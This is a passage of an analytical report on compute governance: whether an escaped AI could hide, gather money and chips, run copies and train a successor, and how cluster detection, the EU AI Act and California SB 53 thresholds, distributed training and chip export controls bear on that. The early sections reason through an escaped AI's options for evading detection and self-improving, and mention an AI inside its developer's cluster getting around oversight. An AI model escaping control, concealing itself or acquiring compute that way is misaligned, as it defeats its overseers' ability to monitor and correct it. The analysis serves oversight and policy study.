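Turchin argues that an escaped AI would need to hide, improve itself and gather resources such as money and computing power, and that these tasks would conflict. Large training runs and gathering resources would both make it easier to observe, but without improvement it would have no advantage over other AIs. It could alternate between the tasks, but this would take longer than training openly with plenty of computing power, and its competitors would keep advancing. He compares the escaped AI to an AI start-up that also has to conceal its owners and aims.

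A commenter on the post objected that companies already conduct large runs in secret, and that almost nothing was known about training at Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines, for example. Turchin conceded the point but replied that the companies supplying their data centres presumably knew who the customers were. A developer can keep the details of a run from the public, but a run on tens of thousands of chips still involves suppliers, a building and a lot of electricity. At the earlier figure of 2.6 megawatts for 2,048 H100s, a cluster of 32,000 would draw about 40 megawatts.

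The conflict is specific to large training runs and is weakest for fine-tuning, which can use the hardware that already runs the model. It disappears when an ally openly supplies the cluster for the ally's own purposes.

Arcee's experience supports the comparison with a start-up. Arcee could sign contracts, hire staff and ask Nvidia for help, and had no reason to hide, yet its base model only matched an open model that was already six months old. An escaped AI with Arcee's budget would probably do worse. It might gain more from switching to a newer open model than from training one, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* lists this among the ways an AI could lower its hardware needs. But the new model would have different weights and might have different goals.

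### Many copies are not a training cluster

In November 2024, METR considered whether rogue AI agents could acquire many GPUs and found no decisive barrier. Its analysis concerned agents that earn money and use it to run more copies of themselves. Running copies requires far less coordination between chips than training does, because separate copies, unlike the chips in a training run, can work without exchanging data. Only the few chips that hold each copy need fast links to one another.

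An AI with 10,000 H100s in separate groups of 32 could run 312 copies of Kimi K3. If each copy handled 64 requests at once, as in AMD's configuration, they would support about 20,000 agents. But no group could hold the 44 terabytes needed to update all of the model's parameters. The AI could still fine-tune adapters or train smaller models, but to train a successor of its own size efficiently, it would need many of the chips on one fast network.

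Hosting costs also limit how many copies an AI could support. At Hyperstack's price, 10,000 H100s would cost about $175 million a year. Each copy would have to earn $64 an hour to cover its hardware, while competing with companies that sell access to the same model or better ones.

Those companies can spread the cost of large systems over many customers. According to Northflank, a hosting company, Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for serving Kimi K3 commercially. DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, says a single user needs at least eight accelerators and generally can't rent five or six, because providers rent them singly or in groups of eight. It concludes that saving money is not a good reason for such a user to host the model. Smaller models are cheaper to host, but their work would also be worth less.

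An AI that could pay $175 million a year could afford a large training run, since 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Finding a suitable cluster would then be a greater obstacle than money.

A large population of copies could also help indirectly. Barnett warns that models capable of automating AI research could make rapid algorithmic progress just by running. They could write code, analyse published results and look for methods that need less computation. It is unclear how much progress they could make without a cluster, because researchers usually have to test ideas by training models. Small experiments can reveal many improvements, but some problems appear only in long training runs, as Arcee found.

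### If the frontier slows down

The argument that an escaped AI would fall behind assumes that legitimate developers keep improving their models. Some researchers reply that modest self-improvement might be enough to keep up if those developers slowed down, perhaps after finding evidence of serious danger. Such a slowdown has become more plausible. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank.

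A simple calculation shows what a pause would change. At 40% utilisation, 2,048 H100s can do 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, about a thirty-ninth of what GPT-6 Astra used. Suppose frontier training stopped at that level while the escaped AI kept improving its algorithms threefold a year. After

ln 39 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 3.3 years

it could start a year-long run that would produce a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra. At a 60-fold rate of improvement, it could start after about 11 months. With the frontier growing fivefold a year and no advantage in algorithms, it would never catch up.

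The threefold rate is probably too high for an AI working alone during a pause. Past improvements came from thousands of researchers with large budgets for experiments, and a pause would stop much of that work. The AI would also need the 2,048 chips on one network for over a year, plus more chips for its research.

Another response is that governments able to slow down the leading developers could probably also restrict an escaped AI's access to chips. Large clusters would be easier to restrict than the small ones that run copies. Barnett thinks it would be substantially harder to restrict running a dangerous model than training one, because the restrictions would have to cover much more hardware. A pause could therefore leave many copies running while preventing them from training a frontier model. How long this worked would depend on how quickly the amount of computation needed for training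 fell.

### Whether it would want a successor

Even an AI with enough hardware might choose not to retrain itself. Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a more capable AI would threaten the AI that built it for the same reasons it would threaten people. The successor might have different goals and be better at pursuing them. Salib says that words such as "want" and "fear" can be read as metaphors, since his argument requires only that the AI act as if it had goals.

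Giving the successor the same training objective would not solve the problem. Suppose an AI's objective rewards it for the paper clips it makes. A successor with its own copy of that objective would get credit only for its own paper clips, so it would compete with the first AI for metal. The first AI could instead have both share a single score, but training does not reliably produce an AI that cares about its score. The resulting AI may value something that coincided with a high score during training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

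Salib gives an example from an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys. During training, there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half were useless. In the same way, an AI that had come to value bending metal into paper clips could train a successor that valued casting them. The successor would score better on the shared objective but fail by the first AI's standards.

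The same concern applies if the AI updates its own parameters, because the result may no longer share its present goals. Salib argues that even an exact copy would be a rival if the AI's goal refers to itself, such as maximising the amount of metal that it bends. He considers faster hardware a less risky improvement because it does not change the weights, but thinks that building it would require many physical actions that people could notice.

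Whether such an AI would improve itself depends on the order in which it acquired three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning a successor. Salib expects recognising the danger to come first, because most people can understand it but few can advance the state of the art in AI. He expects alignment to come last, in which case an AI able to improve itself would hold back until it had solved alignment. He predicts that AI progress would level off around human ability, at least if the decision were left to AIs.

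This could fail in several ways. People might themselves push AIs past human ability, and competition between AIs might lead some to take the risk. Salib thinks AIs could cooperate better than people, for instance by showing each other their code, but acknowledges that this may require solving a hard interpretability problem. He also excludes systems that are unaware of their own goals, which people might use to improve AI without those systems weighing the consequences.

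Newer models would overtake an escaped AI that never trained a successor. If it did train one, it would have to align that successor without a proven method and with fewer chips for testing than any leading developer has. Leike also cites unsolved alignment problems as a reason an escaped model would find it hard to improve itself. Smaller changes, such as a LoRA adapter, offer less improvement, and even limited fine-tuning can alter a model's behaviour in unintended ways.

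Salib's argument applies best to an AI that plans far ahead and cares about preserving its goals. It is less reassuring about an AI pursuing a narrow task, which might start a training job because a better model would help it finish. Redwood Research warns about that kind of behaviour inside a developer's cluster, where the hardware would not stop it either.

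## What rules on training assume about large clusters

Copying a model's weights or training code costs almost nothing, so governments have little chance of controlling either once it is public. Chips are physical, expensive and scarce, and a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of them working together. Many people who want to regulate AI therefore focus on computing power, or compute. They assume that training a frontier model requires a cluster that a government could find.

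### Why large clusters are hard to hide

Colossus 2 draws more electricity than San Diego and cost tens of billions of dollars. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier models, even counting several sites together. A government could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies also record how much compute their customers use, so they know who is renting large amounts.

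Few companies supply AI chips. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon were equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. The largest data centres each held the equivalent of about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. A rule that covered only the largest data centres would therefore leave out most of the world's AI chips, although big companies own many of the rest.

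Outsiders can often estimate a site's computing capacity without its owner's help. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count the cooling units on each building. From the units' size and type, they estimated how much heat the units could remove and how much power the servers could draw. Blurred colours in one image suggested that the fans were turning. They combined this evidence with estimates of Huawei's chip sales and concluded that the site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

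That range is wide, and satellite images cannot show what the chips are training. National totals are even less certain. Published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15 (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*).

### The thresholds in force in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 use training computation to pick out the models that need extra scrutiny. The chip-hours in the table are based on an assumed utilisation of 40%.

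| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| H100-hours to reach it | 7 million | 70 million |
| What counts | All computation used for training | The original run, plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents; large developers must also publish a risk framework |
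| Who can change it | The European Commission | The state legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |

Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the category of models with systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model below that threshold in the category because of what it can do. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that it will. The developer can argue that the model does not belong in the category.

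The notification rule assumes that large training runs are hard to start on short notice. The law's preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, says that this training takes considerable planning, including "the upfront allocation of compute resources". Developers should therefore know in advance that they will cross the threshold.

A developer whose model is in the category must test it for weaknesses, including by simulating attacks, and protect both the model and the hardware that holds it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that these duties also apply to open-source models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that October, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

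California requires every developer of a model above its threshold to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. These risks include a model used inside the company getting around its oversight (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This risk matters here because an AI inside its developer's cluster faces the fewest hardware obstacles to training.

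Neither law limits the size of a training run or cluster, or requires permission to start a run. Grok 4 is above both thresholds, while DeepSeek-V3 and Arcee's Trinity Large are below both. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 Claude models took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those models would not count as frontier models under California's SB 53, even though some of them advanced the frontier. Anthropic would still have duties as a company if it had trained any larger model, but the reports on new models and incidents cover only models above that law's threshold.

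SB 53 also leaves a gap for fine-tuning, because it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. A small company that fine-tuned someone else's very large model for a few hundred dollars would apparently not qualify, however much computation the original training run took.

### Proposals to register clusters or limit training

Some researchers want governments to monitor hardware directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on risks from advanced AI, has drafted an international agreement that would require registration of clusters above a certain size. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) gives the threshold as 16 H100-equivalents, or two ordinary nodes.

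A registration threshold of 16 H100s is far below the size needed for frontier training. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about 50 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a low threshold leaves a wide margin for algorithms to improve, but it would also require many ordinary users to register. Arcee, for example, used 64 H100s, four times the threshold, to customise other companies' models.

Other proposals concern the ability to stop training. Barnett recommends that governments act soon to keep the option of restraining AI development, though he does not assume they should restrain it now. He says the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of dangerous models could remove that option, and that it may be impossible to know when it is gone. He also says his measures would cost relatively little today.

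A cap on training would need much stronger monitoring than current laws do. A company that sells its model openly has good reasons to file the reports that the EU and California require, but a cap would have to work against developers trying to keep their training runs secret. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a paper for MIRI, Rahman (2026) argues that rules based on cluster size may not be enough by themselves and recommends additional measures, including chip tracking and whistleblowing.

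### One company's sites and open networks

Training across several sites does not necessarily make a developer harder to find. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses "distributed" for training at several sites under one organisation's control, such as OpenAI's training of GPT-4.5, and "decentralised" for training on computers that a community contributes, without a central coordinator. The two use much of the same technology but raise different problems for governments.

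Linked data centres still belong to a large company. Heim and Pilz think that each site would remain too big to keep secret and that connecting the sites with enough fibre would require visible construction. Kryś and colleagues expect distributed training mainly to help leading companies get around local electricity shortages, which would reinforce their lead.

Open networks could weaken oversight by letting more people train capable models, which matters most if companies that now release their weights stop doing so. The hardware would also be harder to detect because no single site would stand out. Kryś and colleagues also warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run to escape notice. The EU rule counts total compute, so dividing a run does not change its legal status, but it would make the total harder for an authority to establish.

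Shutting down a run could also be difficult. A court can order a data centre's owner to stop, but in a fully peer-to-peer network the remaining computers could reorganise and continue after some had left. Kryś and colleagues contrast this with the release of open weights, where running a large model for many users still requires specialised hardware that usually sits in big clusters. That gives governments a way to limit the number of copies, though a single copy may need only one server.

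No training network was fully decentralised when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025, and the later Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B runs still relied on central services. A government can contact whoever runs those services, at least for now. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised training is good or bad overall. It could also reduce the concentration of power in a few companies and let people contribute private data without handing it over.

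Reinforcement learning depends less on a single large cluster because the machines that generate attempts can be far apart, as they were for INTELLECT-2 and Composer 2. The size of the biggest site is therefore a weaker guide to the size of the whole job. Transformer reports that spreading out the work could remove the need for some of the large facilities and fibre links that make training easy to monitor. California's threshold counts the computation wherever it takes place, but inspectors looking only for large clusters could miss part of it. For the largest models, they could still look for the cluster that updates the parameters.

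### Why the frontier can stay concentrated while a threshold spreads

Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to keep their lead because low-communication training does not reduce the computation needed. Those companies can also adopt any method that works better than their own. Epoch AI similarly projects that training over the internet is unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade. If these forecasts are right, rules aimed at the largest runs will continue to cover only a few companies.

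*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolates from past growth to predict how many released models will have passed each fixed threshold by the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The two judgements are compatible. GPT-6 Astra used about 100 times the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer can cross the threshold and still be far behind. At October's median advertised price, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $25 million in H100 time. A well-funded start-up could afford that, and more will be able to if training costs keep falling (the access effect described earlier).

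Better algorithms cause a separate problem because they let developers reach the same capability with less computation. At the rates of algorithmic progress given earlier, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in seven months to about two years. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more models well behind the frontier while missing smaller models as capable as those it was meant to catch. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the models behind the frontier, but it would also miss more of the capable smaller ones.

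France and Germany pushed to raise the AI Act's threshold for "systemic" AI models to reduce the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption that a model above it is systemic. As of April 2026, the European Commission had not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

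The EU can partly compensate by designating smaller models. California's legislators chose to focus on the frontier and spare smaller companies, but acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027, and every year after that.

### States and the supply of chips

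Unlike a small group, which has to find a cluster, a state can build its own, and another country's reporting rules cannot stop it from training there. Foreign governments can try to limit the state's supply of chips and detect what it builds.

Limited supply can make a cluster smaller and raise its cost and power use per unit of computing capacity, as at Horinger. The site is one of China's largest, but Colossus 2 has about 14 times its capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its cost at $6.4 billion and the power for its servers at 170 megawatts. The cost works out to about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $33,000 at Colossus 2. Horinger also uses about two and a half times as much power per H100-equivalent, even without counting its cooling. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, and Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind Colossus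 2 until at least then.

Horinger is large enough for a training run that crosses both legal thresholds. It could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days at 40% utilisation, or 48 days at Huawei's best published rate. The chip shortage therefore limits the number and speed of China's large runs more than its ability to carry out one.

American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, are a major cause of that shortage. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030 because the controls restrict its most important ways to expand. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to an accelerator. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei obtained ten times its domestic supply of this memory from abroad in 2028, its computing output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.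 Kryś and colleagues suggest also considering memory speed and the links inside a node when setting export controls, since both matter so much for large-scale training.

Chinese-made chips still limit the reach of rules that track only Nvidia's sales. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. If the claim is accurate, at least one Chinese company besides Huawei has made domestic chips work at that scale, despite their immature software.

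Imports could add more to China's computing power than domestic production in the next few years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, about 12 times Horinger's capacity. It forecasts the equivalent of 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

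ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses rented compute without a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. Rented chips are in one respect easier to regulate than those at Horinger, because the government of the country where they are located can require the provider to say who is using them and to cut that customer off.
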